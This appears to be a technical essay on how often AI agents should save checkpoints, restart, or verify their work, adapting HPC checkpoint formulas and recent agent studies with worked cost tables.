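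A capable model can also shorten a task by doing many steps at once. Zhao, Guo and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 maths problems in which each problem used the previous answer. When the model solved one problem at a time, with a check after each, it got all 70 chains right and used 3,217 input tokens (word fragments that the model reads) per chain. A single call for the whole chain used 1,311 input tokens and got 65 of 70 final answers right. If a check that used no tokens could catch the wrong answers, and repeated calls succeeded equally often, restarting until the answer was right would take about 1,400 input tokens per chain. That figure excludes the model's output, which may cost more than its input.

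Restarting is also safer when nobody knows how far an error has spread. If a test at the end of the 100-step example fails, a snapshot from step 90 contains an error in 97% of cases, one from step 50 in 73%, and one from step 10 in 21%. Only the starting state is certain to be free of errors. An agent that resumes from step 50 and fails the test again cannot tell whether it made a new error or inherited an old one. Checks along the way reduce this problem, but they also add work.

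### Where agents depart from the model

The formulas assume a constant error rate, but in the tests by Zhao, Guo and colleagues, the rate varied sharply from one state of the calculation to another. They prove that if the error rate stays within limits, so does the expected number of steps. If each step's error rate is between 1% and 3%, a 100-step task that is tested only at the end and restarted after each failure takes between 273 and 2,103 steps on average. With a check at every step and resuming from the last checkpoint, it takes between 101 and 103. An engineer who knows the error rate only roughly can therefore predict the number of steps quite well when resuming, but can barely predict it when restarting.

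The limits hold only if the rate stays in that range after every failure. An agent that makes the same mistake on each attempt breaks this condition, and more restarts will not help it.

Averages over different environments can be misleading in a similar way. In an example by Sodre, a system is equally likely to be in a good environment, where failures are less frequent than completed jobs, or a bad one, where they are at least as frequent. Its efficiency is zero in the bad environment, however good the other one is. A company that runs agents on many code repositories could see the same pattern, with a few repositories using most of the computing time.

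The distinction between RESTART and REPLACE is also less clear for agents. A computer program that starts over usually has the same work to do, but an agent may choose a different plan with fewer steps. If task length depends mainly on the plan, a restart is closer to REPLACE and can even help by cutting off a long-winded attempt. If the length comes from the task, as with a migration of 300 database tables, every attempt involves the same work and the results for RESTART apply. A harness that limits the number of steps also caps task length, so strictly speaking the heavy-tail theorem no longer holds, but the table shows that a limit of 400 steps helps little.

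Counting steps can overstate the cost of restarting. When a harness sends the whole history with every query, later steps cost more than earlier ones. If a step's cost is proportional to its position in the task, restarting in the 100-step example costs about 2.2 times as much as an error-free run, instead of 3.3 times, because most failed attempts end early. The difference is smaller with providers that charge less for text the model has already processed.

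The most serious problem with starting over is that it may not restore the starting conditions. *Time Inhomogeneity in Longest Gap and Longest Run Problems* (Asmussen, Ivanovs and Nielsen, 2015) studies jobs whose failure rate changes with the total time elapsed since the first attempt. If the rate rises quickly enough, a restarted job may never finish. For a one-hour job, the threshold is a rate that grows like the natural logarithm of the hours elapsed, which reaches only 4.6 failures per hour after 100 hours. An agent's failed attempts could raise its error rate if they leave half-converted records in a remote database or use up a service's daily quota of requests. Starting again in a new sandbox would not repair the records or restore the quota. In the customer-database example, an agent that starts from scratch after sending the emails would find the postcodes in the live database already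 damaged, and it might send all 40,000 emails again.

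## How often to save a checkpoint

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work a system has to repeat after a failure. Operators of large computers have used the same short formula to balance the two since the 1970s. The formula applies to detected errors, such as crashes, which leave the last checkpoint intact.

### The Young–Daly formula

Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures, and τ (the Greek letter tau) the working time between one save and the next. Checkpointing has two costs:

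1. The system pauses for C after every τ of work, so saving adds C/τ to each unit of work.
2. A failure strikes once per M on average, and on average about halfway through an interval. The system then has to redo about τ/2 of work, which adds τ/(2M).

Together these give

overhead ≈ C/τ + τ/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its derivative is zero, −C/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives

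τ = √(2CM)

At this interval each term equals √(C/(2M)), so the lowest possible overhead is √(2C/M). Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues explain in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (2024) that a well-tuned system spends as much time saving as it spends repeating lost work. A system that loses far more time to repeated work than to saving should save more often.

Young derived the formula in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974) because operators were relying on rules of thumb that nobody had justified. His example was an IBM mainframe on which a job failed every 14.7 hours on average and a save took 15 seconds. The best interval was 21 minutes, with an overhead of about 2.4%.

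The interval can be approximate. If it is x times the ideal length, the overhead is (x + 1/x)/2 times the minimum. An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the overhead by 25%, and one three times the ideal length raises it by 67%. The ideal interval is proportional to the square root of M, so an estimate of M that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by only a factor of two.

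### Daly's correction and where the simple formula fails

The derivation above assumes that C and τ are both much shorter than M. Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, dropped that assumption. In his model, failures can strike at any time, including during a save or a restart, and several can strike in a row. If a restart takes time R, a long job with T of work takes an expected total of

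total time = (T/τ) · e^(R/M) · M(e^((τ + C)/M) − 1)

The last factor is the previous section's formula for restarting, applied to one interval and its save instead of the whole job. The job has T/τ such intervals. The factor e^(R/M) accounts for restarts, some of which fail and have to begin again.

No elementary formula gives the exact minimum, but Daly found a close approximation:

τ ≈ √(2CM) · [1 + ⅓√(C/(2M)) + ⅑(C/(2M))] − C, if C < 2M

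τ ≈ M, if C ≥ 2M

A job that uses this interval takes at most 0.2% longer than the minimum. Daly tested the model against simulations of a 500-hour job with five-minute saves and ten-minute restarts. The table compares the simple formula with Daly's. The simple estimate of extra time includes R/M for restarts.

| Mean time between failures | Interval from √(2CM) | Daly's interval | Extra time, simple estimate | Extra time, Daly's model |
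|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 120 min | 117 min | 9% | 10% |
| 6 hours | 60 min | 57 min | 19% | 22% |
| 15 minutes | 12.2 min | 9.1 min | 148% | 401% |

With a failure every 15 minutes, the simple estimate of the extra time is far too low because it leaves out repeated failures. The simple formula's interval still works quite well, though: under Daly's model, saving every 12.2 minutes, as the formula suggests, instead of every 9.1 makes the job only about 3% longer.

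Restart time multiplies the total running time but does not affect the best interval. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a formula in which it does affect the interval. For a failure every hour, 30-second saves and 16-minute recoveries, that formula gives an interval of 9.2 minutes instead of 7.7. The interval is longer because the formula adds repeated work to the time between failures instead of counting it as part of that time. The difference hardly matters in practice, since by the simple formula the longer interval raises the overhead by less than 2%.

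A more serious problem is that Young and Daly both assume memoryless failures, meaning the chance of a failure in the next minute does not depend on how long the system has been running. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that real processor failures fit other distributions better, including some in which failures are most common early on. In that case, the first intervals should be shorter than later ones. Nobody knows the optimal schedule for such failures, but according to the survey, the simple formula is good enough in many situations.

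*Checkpointing strategies to protect parallel jobs from non-memoryless fail-stop errors* (Benoit, Perotin and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that chooses each interval to maximise the expected efficiency until the next failure. In simulations where early failures were very common, jobs using this method finished 1.9 times as fast on average as with the Young–Daly interval, and up to 4.2 times as fast on newly installed machines.

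### Intervals in current model training

Training a large language model can occupy hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks, and one failed GPU can stop them all. *From Detection to Recovery* describes a 504-GPU run that stopped abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of training, or once every 56.2 hours on average. Saving a checkpoint briefly paused the GPUs each time.

| Text length (tokens) | Save time | Actual interval | Best interval | Time spent saving | Time repeating work | Total | Lowest possible total |
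|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 18 s | 133.5 min | 44.9 min | 0.22% | 1.98% | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32K | 31.7 s | 199 min | 59.7 min | 0.27% | 2.95% | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100K | 30 s | 81.5 min | 58.1 min | 0.61% | 1.21% | 1.82% | 1.72% |

In the first two phases, the interval was about three times too long, and the run lost roughly ten times as much time to repeated work as to saving. The interval in the third phase was close to optimal. In the first phase, the share of time lost was only 0.87 percentage points above the optimum, but over 30 days that comes to about six hours of work for the entire cluster.

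These figures are approximate because the engineers estimated the save times from measurements taken every 30 seconds, and because the stops were not memoryless. Operators ended some runs just after a save and lost only three to six minutes of work, while some unexpected failures destroyed two to three hours. Counting only the unexpected failures would make both M and the best interval longer. The average loss was 0.98 hours, fairly close to the 1.1 hours that the formula predicts for the first phase's interval.

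Each restart also took an average of 33 minutes to load the checkpoint and the training data. At this failure rate, that adds about 1% to the training time, regardless of how often checkpoints were saved. Faster loading could therefore have saved about as much time as a better interval.

Inclusion AI's *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes training Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model, on 2,016 GPUs. The team used the same formula, written in terms of failures per day, and saved every 48 minutes. It also cut the time per save from 269 seconds to 30 by storing information about the checkpoint's layout instead of recomputing it each time. Saving then took 0.82% of training time, down from 2.43%.

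That is a threefold drop from a ninefold faster save, which matches the formula if the team also shortens the interval. At the best interval, the share of time spent saving is √(C/(2M)), so dividing C by nine divides the share by three. The time lost to repeated work should fall by the same factor. Inclusion AI does not give its failure rate, but 48 minutes would be the best interval for 30-second saves if failures came once every 38 hours.

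Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts that can break. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) considers jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs that run for more than two days. These jobs would spend about 90% of their time on useful work if saves and restarts took five minutes each and checkpoints were saved at the Young–Daly interval. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a projection of one failure every 14 minutes for a job on 131,072 GPUs. At that failure rate, by Daly's formula, 30-second saves would add about a third to the training time even at the best interval, and one-second saves would add about 5%.

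Engineers are therefore working to make saves faster or to run them in the background. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports a 77% cut in the time that each save holds up training, which by the formula roughly halves the best interval between saves. *TierCheck* (2026) tests taking a snapshot after every training iteration. After a software failure, it loads its base checkpoint from local memory in about five seconds.

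Leto avoids returning to an earlier state after some failures. It keeps the model's working state in memory that belongs to a separate process, so the state survives if the training process crashes but the hardware still works. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpointing systems they compared it with.

### Applying the formula to agents

The formula carries over to an agent as follows.

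| Symbol | In model training | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| C | Time that saving the model holds up training | Time that a snapshot keeps the agent waiting |
| M | Mean time between failures of the job | Mean time between interruptions, such as tool crashes or lost sessions |
| τ | Training time between saves | Working time between snapshots |
| R | Time to reload the model and data | Time to restore the sandbox and context |

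Only interruptions that destroy work count towards M. If a request to the model times out and the harness can resend it, the agent loses a few seconds but does not need a rollback. If a browser crashes and loses a half-completed form, the agent has to roll back.

An agent normally saves between steps, so the interval has to be a whole number of steps. *GoCkpt* (2025) makes the same conversion for training steps. The number of steps between checkpoints is

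k ≈ √(2CM) / (time per step)

Suppose each step takes 10 seconds and an interruption comes every 500 seconds on average, or once every 50 steps. This is the same rate as in the 100-step example if every error is detected immediately. If a snapshot takes 5 seconds, the formula gives an interval of √(2 × 5 × 500) ≈ 71 seconds, or about seven steps. If a snapshot takes 10 milliseconds, the formula gives about 3 seconds, which is less than one step, so the agent should save after every step.

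The table adds two more snapshot times and calculates the overhead with Daly's full model, leaving out restart time.

| Snapshot time | √(2CM) | Best whole number of steps | Extra time at that interval | Extra time if saving after every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 3.2 s | 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 s | 32 s | 3 | 6.6% | 11% |
| 5 s | 71 s | 7 | 16% | 52% |
| 30 s | 173 s | 15 | 44% | 316% |

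A 100-step task with no checkpoints would take 219% extra time. Saving after every step with a 30-second snapshot is therefore worse than never saving, but saving every 15 steps is much better than either. The simple formula gives an interval of 17 steps, which adds almost the same amount of time as 15.

Saving after every step is better than saving after every second step when C is less than the step time squared, divided by M. Here the limit is 0.2 seconds. Of the systems measured earlier, DeltaBox is far below it, git is close to it and whole virtual machines are above it. The value of 500 seconds for M is an assumption, and a team would have to measure M for its own agents. But if interruptions were ten times rarer, the limit would be 20 milliseconds, so saving after every step would still be better with the 10-millisecond snapshot.

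A slow snapshot can also be cheap if the agent does not have to wait for it. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues give a version of the formula for systems that keep working during a save:

τ = √(2(1 − α)CM)

Here α is the speed of work during the save as a fraction of normal speed. If saving does not slow the work, α is 1 and the best interval is zero, so the system should save at every opportunity. An agent can avoid slowing its work by saving while it waits for the model's next response, as DeltaBox does. A 5-second snapshot adds almost no delay if the response takes 8 seconds and nothing in the sandbox needs to run in the meantime.

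### Assumptions that agents break

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, but some of an agent's actions are riskier than others. A harness that can recognise a risky command, such as one that rewrites a whole database table, should save a checkpoint just before running it, even if it saved one a moment ago.

Failures also cluster. Young noticed that this happens with human programmers "because you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". An agent that restores a checkpoint and repeats the command that crashed its sandbox has the same problem. Benoit and colleagues mention schedules for supercomputers with two intervals, one for normal operation and another for periods of frequent failures. A harness could similarly save more often for a while after each rollback.

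The formula also assumes that every second of work is equally hard to repeat. An agent might list a directory in one step and spend 40 minutes compiling a program in the next. It might also get an answer from a person who then goes home for the day. It makes sense to save right after the steps that are hard to repeat, whatever interval the formula gives.

An algorithm by Toueg and Babaoglu, cited by Benoit and colleagues, finds the best places to save when the steps and their durations are known in advance. It uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution for the whole chain of steps from solutions for shorter chains. A chain of 100 steps has 5,050 possible stretches between saves, so the calculation is easy. But an agent usually decides its next step only after seeing the result of the last one. A simpler rule is to add up the time or money it would take to repeat the steps since the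 last save, and to save again when the total passes a set limit.

The formula also leaves out storage. During the 504-GPU run, storage use grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly because of checkpoint files. An agent's snapshots are much smaller, especially with copy-on-write, but saving after every step produces many of them. Saxena and colleagues point out that a failure during a save can ruin the checkpoint being written, so the harness also needs to keep an earlier one to fall back on.

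One interval may not suit every kind of failure. Supercomputers often use several levels of checkpoint, with frequent saves to memory for minor failures and less frequent saves to remote disks in case a whole machine fails. An agent's 10-millisecond snapshot in memory would be lost if its host machine failed. If copying the snapshot to another machine takes 5 seconds and hosts fail once a day, the formula gives an interval of about 15 minutes between copies, in addition to the local snapshot after every step.

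### When snapshots are cheap, checking is the bottleneck

An agent that takes a 10-millisecond snapshot at each step spends one second saving during a 100-step task that takes at least 1,000 seconds, so faster snapshots would gain almost nothing. Finding out which of the 100 snapshots are good still takes a lot of work.

Checking for silent errors can take nearly as many tokens as the work itself. When Zhao, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra whether a step of its calculation was right, the check used 0.874 times as many tokens as the step. Checking all 100 steps would add 87% to the cost of the task, compared with 0.1% for saving after every step. Checks therefore need their own interval, which should be shorter than √(2CM) because an error found only at the next check wastes the whole interval's work instead of half of it.

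## Combining checkpoints with verification to catch unnoticed errors

A silent error can end up in the checkpoint that the agent later returns to. A crash leaves the last checkpoint intact, but after a silent error the program keeps running and saves its bad state on schedule. Suppose the agent in the customer-database example strips the leading zeros from the postcodes at step 40, and the harness takes a snapshot at step 41. Rolling back to that snapshot restores the damaged postcodes.

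Supercomputers have the same problem, for instance when cosmic radiation flips a bit in memory. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, describe a simple remedy, which is to check the state just before each save:

1. The system works for a while, then runs a verifier on the result.
2. If the verifier finds no error, the system saves a checkpoint and can delete the previous one.
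3. If the verifier finds an error, the system returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the work.

An agent's verifier might be a test suite, a database query that counts postcodes of the wrong length, or another model that reviews the changes. If the verifier never misses an error, the last checkpoint is always good, and the system needs to keep only that one.

### The best interval between checks

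Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, extended the Young–Daly formula to systems that check before each save. Let V be the time a check takes. As before, C is the time to save, M the mean time between errors and τ the working time between saves. There are again two costs:

1. Checking and saving after every τ of work adds (V + C)/τ to each unit of work.
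2. An error strikes once per M on average, and the system then has to repeat the whole segment, which adds τ/M.

Together these give

overhead ≈ (V + C)/τ + τ/M

The total is lowest where −(V + C)/τ² + 1/M = 0, which gives

τ = √((V + C)M)

and an overhead of 2√((V + C)/M).

The factor of 2 in the Young–Daly formula, √(2CM), disappears for silent errors because a silent error wastes a whole segment, while a crash wastes half a segment on average. Even if a silent error occurs in the first minute, the system keeps running until the check at the end of the segment finds it.

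Suppose an agent with ten-second steps makes a silent error every 500 seconds on average, a check takes 40 seconds and a snapshot takes almost no time. The best interval is then about 141 seconds, or 14 steps, and the estimated overhead is 57%. That estimate is too low, because some segments fail more than once. Aupy and colleagues also derive the exact expected time for a segment, where R is the time to restore a checkpoint:

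time per segment = e^(τ/M)(τ + V) + (e^(τ/M) − 1)R + C

With instant restores, this gives an overhead of 70%.

If saving is slow and checking is quick, it helps to check several times per save. With three evenly spaced checks, an error in the first third of a segment wastes only that third, and the average loss falls from a whole segment to two-thirds of one. As checks are added, the average loss approaches half a segment, the same as for a crash. For a sandbox that needs 30 seconds to save, with a two-second test and an error every 5,000 seconds, the simple estimate is that three checks per save instead of one reduce the overhead from 16% to 14%.

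Agents more often have snapshots that take little work and checks that take a lot. The harness can then save several times per check and, when a check fails, test the older snapshots to find the last good one. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, found that this helps only when saving takes much less time than checking. With six-second saves and 100-second checks, the best plan was to check before every third save. Testing old snapshots can also take more work than it avoids. If an agent checks every 12 steps and a check takes as much work as four steps, finding the exact point of the error avoids repeating about six steps on average. But even a search that halves the range each time needs three or four checks, which take as much work as 12 to 16 steps, so repeating the whole segment takes less work.

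### When errors surface late

Without a verifier, a system can't detect an error until its effects appear, and it then needs a checkpoint from before the error occurred. Keeping several checkpoints can help, but Aupy and colleagues' 2017 paper lists three drawbacks. The checkpoints take up storage, and all of them may date from after the error. Most seriously, even with unlimited storage, nobody knows which checkpoint to trust because nobody knows when the error occurred.

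Aupy and colleagues calculate the risk that every stored checkpoint is bad. They consider a ten-day job on a machine that has an error every 8.8 hours, detects it after about 18 minutes on average, and keeps three checkpoints. If a save takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the risk of losing every good checkpoint during the job is about one in 2,600. If a save takes one minute, the best interval drops below 35 minutes and the risk rises to about one in two, because the three checkpoints cover much less time. Saving every 111 minutes instead would reduce the risk to one in 10,000, but the share of time wasted would rise from just under 10% to 15%.

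Fast snapshots create the same danger for agents. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a median of 17 steps, the gap Hu and colleagues measured in desktop tasks. A harness that saves after every step would need to keep about 113 snapshots for a 99% chance of still having a good one. One that saves every 12 steps would need ten or eleven.

Late detection does not change how often a system should save, provided that it keeps every checkpoint and can identify the good ones. Lu, Zheng and Chien proposed longer intervals for errors that take longer to surface. Aupy and colleagues proved that this was wrong and that √(2CM) is still a good approximation of the best interval. The delay adds the same amount of wasted time to every error whatever the interval, just as restart time does.

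Some verifiers can detect an error only after its effects have grown. Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme for this case in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*. Suppose a verifier always catches an error within ten steps, counting the step where it struck. The system checks its state every nine steps and keeps two checkpoints. When a check passes, the new state may still contain a recent error, but the more recent checkpoint must be good, because the check would have caught any error in it. The system can therefore delete the older checkpoint and save the new state. When a check fails, the system returns to the older of its two checkpoints.

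The scheme works only if there is a limit on how long an error can stay hidden, and an agent's errors have no such limit. The stripped postcodes might be noticed at the next step, when the agent looks up an address, or months later, when a parcel goes missing.

### A checkpoint law for language-model agents

The formula by Zhao, Guo and colleagues that gave 754 and 102 steps in the comparison of restarting and resuming also covers the cost of checking. Let c_v be the cost of a check, measured in model calls, with one call per step. An attempt at a segment of k steps costs k + c_v and succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, so the agent needs (1 − ε)^(−k) attempts on average. A task of n steps has n/k segments, which gives an expected cost of

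T(k) = (n/k)(k + c_v)(1 − ε)^(−k)

This assumes a perfect verifier, independent errors and free snapshots. To find the best interval, write β for −ln(1 − ε) and take the logarithm of T(k)/n, which is ln(1 + c_v/k) + βk. Its derivative is zero when k² + c_v·k = c_v/β, and the positive solution is

k* = ½(√(c_v² + 4c_v/β) − c_v)

When errors are rare and the checking overhead c_v is small, this is close to √(c_v/ε). That is the same as the silent-error formula, because the mean number of steps between errors is 1/ε.

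If each check in the 100-step example takes as much compute as four model calls, the exact formula gives k* ≈ 12.2 and the square-root approximation gives 14.1.

| Steps between checks (k) | Steps run | Checks run | Total cost in model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 102 | 510 |
| 5 | 111 | 22 | 199 |
| 10 | 122 | 12 | 171 |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5 | 180 |
| 50 | 275 | 5.5 | 297 |
| 100 | 754 | 7.5 | 784 |

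The total work is lowest, at about 170, with eight segments of 12 or 13 steps. Any interval from 5 to 25 steps requires at most 17% more work, so a rough estimate of the error rate is good enough. Checking after every step triples the minimum work, and checking only at the end more than quadruples it.

The formula also assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however long the segment is. That is roughly true of a test suite, but a reviewer who reads every step takes longer over longer segments. If the work is proportional to the number of steps, waiting saves none of it, and the agent should check after every step. If only part of the work is fixed, the best interval is between one step and the formula's interval. For example, it falls from 12 steps to 10 when a check takes four calls plus half a call per step.

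### Tests with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested the law on the 16-step chains of arithmetic described earlier. They estimated GPT-6 Astra's error rate on one set of chains and made their forecasts before running the model on new chains. In the first test, a program checked the answers without mistakes, and the researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls. They predicted that the best interval between checks would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and the measurements agreed each time. With a check every four steps, each counted as one call, the forecast total was 24.4 calls and the measured total was 24.2.

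The second test compared several policies on 100 new chains each, including no checks, majority votes among repeated answers, a check on each step, rollback of whole segments, and a combination of step checks and rollback. The target was a failure rate of at most 10%. Before the test, the researchers used their rule to choose rollback with a check every four steps. That policy failed on one chain in 100 and used 25.2 calls per chain, exactly as forecast, and no other policy that met the target used fewer calls. In a separate test without checks, the model got 51 of 100 chains right. Taking the most common of 15 answers at every step worked on all six chains where the researchers tried it, but it takes 240 calls per chain.

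The comparison depended on an unusually good check. A program combined the arithmetic in each segment into a single expression and calculated the right result directly. The researchers counted each check as 0.874 model calls, as if the model had done it. Few real tasks have a program that can calculate the right answer, and those that do have little need for an agent. The test therefore supports the formula's predictions about the number of model calls, but it does not show that an agent can find such a reliable check for software or office work.

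### Verifiers that make mistakes

Real verifiers accept some wrong steps and reject some right ones. Let p_a be the chance that a check passes a wrong step and p_r the chance that it rejects a right one. Suppose the agent retries each step until an attempt passes t independent checks. Then, for each attempt:

- the chance that it is right and passes is a = (1 − ε)(1 − p_r)^t;
- the chance that it is wrong and passes is b = ε·p_a^t.

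The share of accepted steps that are wrong is q = b/(a + b), and the agent needs 1/(a + b) attempts per step on average. The whole task succeeds with probability (1 − q)^n.

The table applies this to the 100-step example, with a verifier that passes 10% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones.

| Independent checks per attempt | Success rate | Steps run | Checks run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 100 | 0 |
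| 1 | 80.7% | 107 | 107 |
| 2 | 97.8% | 113 | 226 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 119 | 357 |

Each extra check multiplies the odds that an accepted step is wrong by p_a/(1 − p_r), which is about 0.105 here. With a single check per attempt, the agent could reach 90% success only if the verifier accepted no more than about 5% of wrong steps. A verifier that is too strict also makes the agent redo correct work. If it rejected half of all right steps and each attempt had to pass two checks, the agent would need about four attempts per step.

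The jump from 80.7% to 97.8% depends on the two checks being independent, and in practice they rarely are. If a model misses an error because the wrong answer looks plausible, it will probably miss it again on a second check. Suppose the verifier still passes 10% of wrong steps, but they are the same 10% on every check. A second check then catches no additional errors and only rejects more right steps, so the success rate falls slightly, to 79.8%.

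Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's mistakes as a verifier depended on the answer it was checking. It also accepted its own natural errors at a different rate from errors the researchers had planted. A team that tests its verifier on planted errors could therefore badly misjudge how many real ones it misses. Following a model's review with a different kind of check, such as a test suite, should help more than asking the same model twice.

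Running the work twice and comparing the results has the same weakness. Benoit and colleagues note that engineers assume two random faults on a supercomputer will never produce the same wrong result. But two runs of the same language model can easily contain the same error, so matching results are weak evidence that the work is correct.

Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured the error rates of a program that checks shell commands before an agent runs them. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of valid ones. If every error in the 100-step example were an invalid command, the formula would give a success rate of about 91%. But the formula assumes that each attempt at a correct step has an independent chance of passing. That assumption fails when a tool's help text omits a valid option, because the program relies on the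 help text to check options and will reject that option every time. All of its false alarms came from this check. When the program checked only syntax and whether the tool exists, it raised no false alarms but caught only half of the errors, which would give a success rate of 36%.

A command can also be valid but do the wrong thing, like the script that stripped the postcodes. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that steps in when a coding agent's actions match fixed patterns, such as loops. In 35 of 152 failed runs, it never stepped in. The agents in those runs had changed the wrong part of the code, used faulty logic or fixed only part of the bug.

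A quick, imperfect check can be useful alongside a thorough one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues give an example of a 1,020-step task with a 5% error rate. A quick check takes 0.2 calls, passes 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. A perfect check of a whole segment takes two calls. With only the perfect check, the best interval between checks is about five steps, and the task takes 1.81 calls per step. With only the quick check, applied twice to keep the chance of failure below 5%, it takes 1.63 calls per step. With one quick check per step and a perfect check every 51 steps, it takes 1.41, and the final result is always right.

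### People as verifiers

A person can also act as the verifier, but checking every step may take as long as doing the task by hand. For *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and processing invoices. Most looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check.

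The researchers turned this pattern into a model for choosing when to ask for confirmation. It works backwards from the last step and, for each confirmed step, calculates the expected time to finish with every possible next check. The inputs are the time a person needs to confirm a result or inspect a step, the time the agent needs to redo a step, and each step's chance of success. Unlike the law by Zhao, Guo and colleagues, the model assumes that the person finds the first wrong step, so the agent keeps the good work before that step.

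The intervals between confirmations can also vary. In one example, five steps succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Once the user has confirmed the first step, the best plan is to confirm the second and third separately and the last two together.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each type of task twice, once with checks at points the model selected and once with a single check at the end. The extra checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

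The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Every run in the timed comparison contained an error, but at the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks would only add time to those runs. The experiment with people also did not include a simpler rule, such as checking every four steps, so it is better evidence for checking along the way than for the model's exact schedule.

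People also make mistakes when verifying, although the model assumes they don't. In 5 of the 40 trials in the first study, participants missed an existing error, including two trials with hotel bookings where it was unclear what counted as wrong. The model also measures cost only in time. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent seems.

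### Checking more often when a run goes badly

An interval based on an average error rate is the same for every run. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested this approach on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs. An agent using GPT-5-mini fixed 145 of them on its own. The researchers then added a monitor, GPT-5.2, which reviewed the agent's progress at regular intervals and gave advice. Of the 155 bugs the agent had failed to fix alone, it now fixed 23.9% with a review every 3 steps but only 14.2% with one every 15. Of the 145 it had fixed alone, it fixed at least 88.3% at every interval, and reviews every 15 steps used a third fewer tokens than reviews every 3.

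A harness cannot determine in advance which group a task belongs to, so the researchers' system, Cadence, uses the monitor's latest verdict to set the time of the next review. The first review comes after five steps. If the agent seems to be on track, the monitor adds advice and the interval grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent seems to be in serious trouble, Cadence discards the agent's next action before it runs, asks for a different one and resets the interval to five. This needs no snapshot because the discarded action never ran, but it does not undo damage from earlier steps.

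The table shows results for a weaker agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the same 300 bugs.

| Review schedule | Monitor can discard actions | Bugs fixed | Tokens per task | Reviews per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 17.0% | 1.42 million | 0 |
| Every 5 steps | No | 34.0% | 1.75 million | 10.1 |
| Every 3 steps | Yes | 45.7% | 1.18 million | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | Yes | 42.0% | 1.20 million | 8.0 |
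| Every 7 steps | Yes | 33.3% | 1.03 million | 5.1 |
| Adaptive (Cadence) | Yes | 42.3% | 1.03 million | 5.9 |

With the same number of tokens, the adaptive schedule fixed 9 percentage points more of the bugs than reviews every seven steps. Reviews every three steps used 15% more tokens than Cadence and fixed slightly more bugs, but the difference in bugs fixed was not statistically significant. Adapting the interval therefore mainly reduced the number of tokens used for monitoring. The ability to discard actions mattered more for the success rate, which rose from 34% to 42% with reviews every five steps.

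Some of the improvement may also have come from the monitor being a stronger model than the agent. When the agent used GPT-5-mini, Cadence raised its success rate by only 4.7 points, from 48.3% to 53.0%. The researchers attribute the smaller gain partly to shorter runs, which gave the monitor fewer chances to intervene. In 23 of the 284 failed runs they analysed across two agents, the agent finished before the first review was due. A required check before the agent submits its work would cover those runs.

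## Choosing where to roll back to and what to remember

Even with fast snapshots and good checks, a harness must decide when to abandon the current attempt, which checkpoint to restore, and what to keep from the abandoned attempt. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, point out that each decision can go wrong in two ways. Abandoning an attempt too early cuts off exploration that might have worked, while abandoning it too late lets the error spread. Restoring a checkpoint from too far back throws away good work, and restoring one that is too recent leaves the cause in place. An agent that forgets too much may repeat its mistake, and one that draws too broad a lesson may rule out options that would have worked.

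Suppose the agent in the customer-database example finishes copying the tables at step 30, writes the faulty conversion script at step 40, and fails a postcode check at step 50. A checkpoint from step 45 still contains the script, and one from step 10 loses most of the copying, so the best choice is the checkpoint from step 39. After rolling back, the agent should remember that its script treated postcodes as numbers, but not that it has converted the customer table, since the rollback undid the conversion.

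### Remembering too little or too much

If the harness restores both the files and the context exactly, the model sees the same text as before and will probably make the same decision. *Quine* (2026), a design for running agents as operating-system processes, calls for "rollback without amnesia", which means undoing an attempt's effects but keeping what the agent learned from it.

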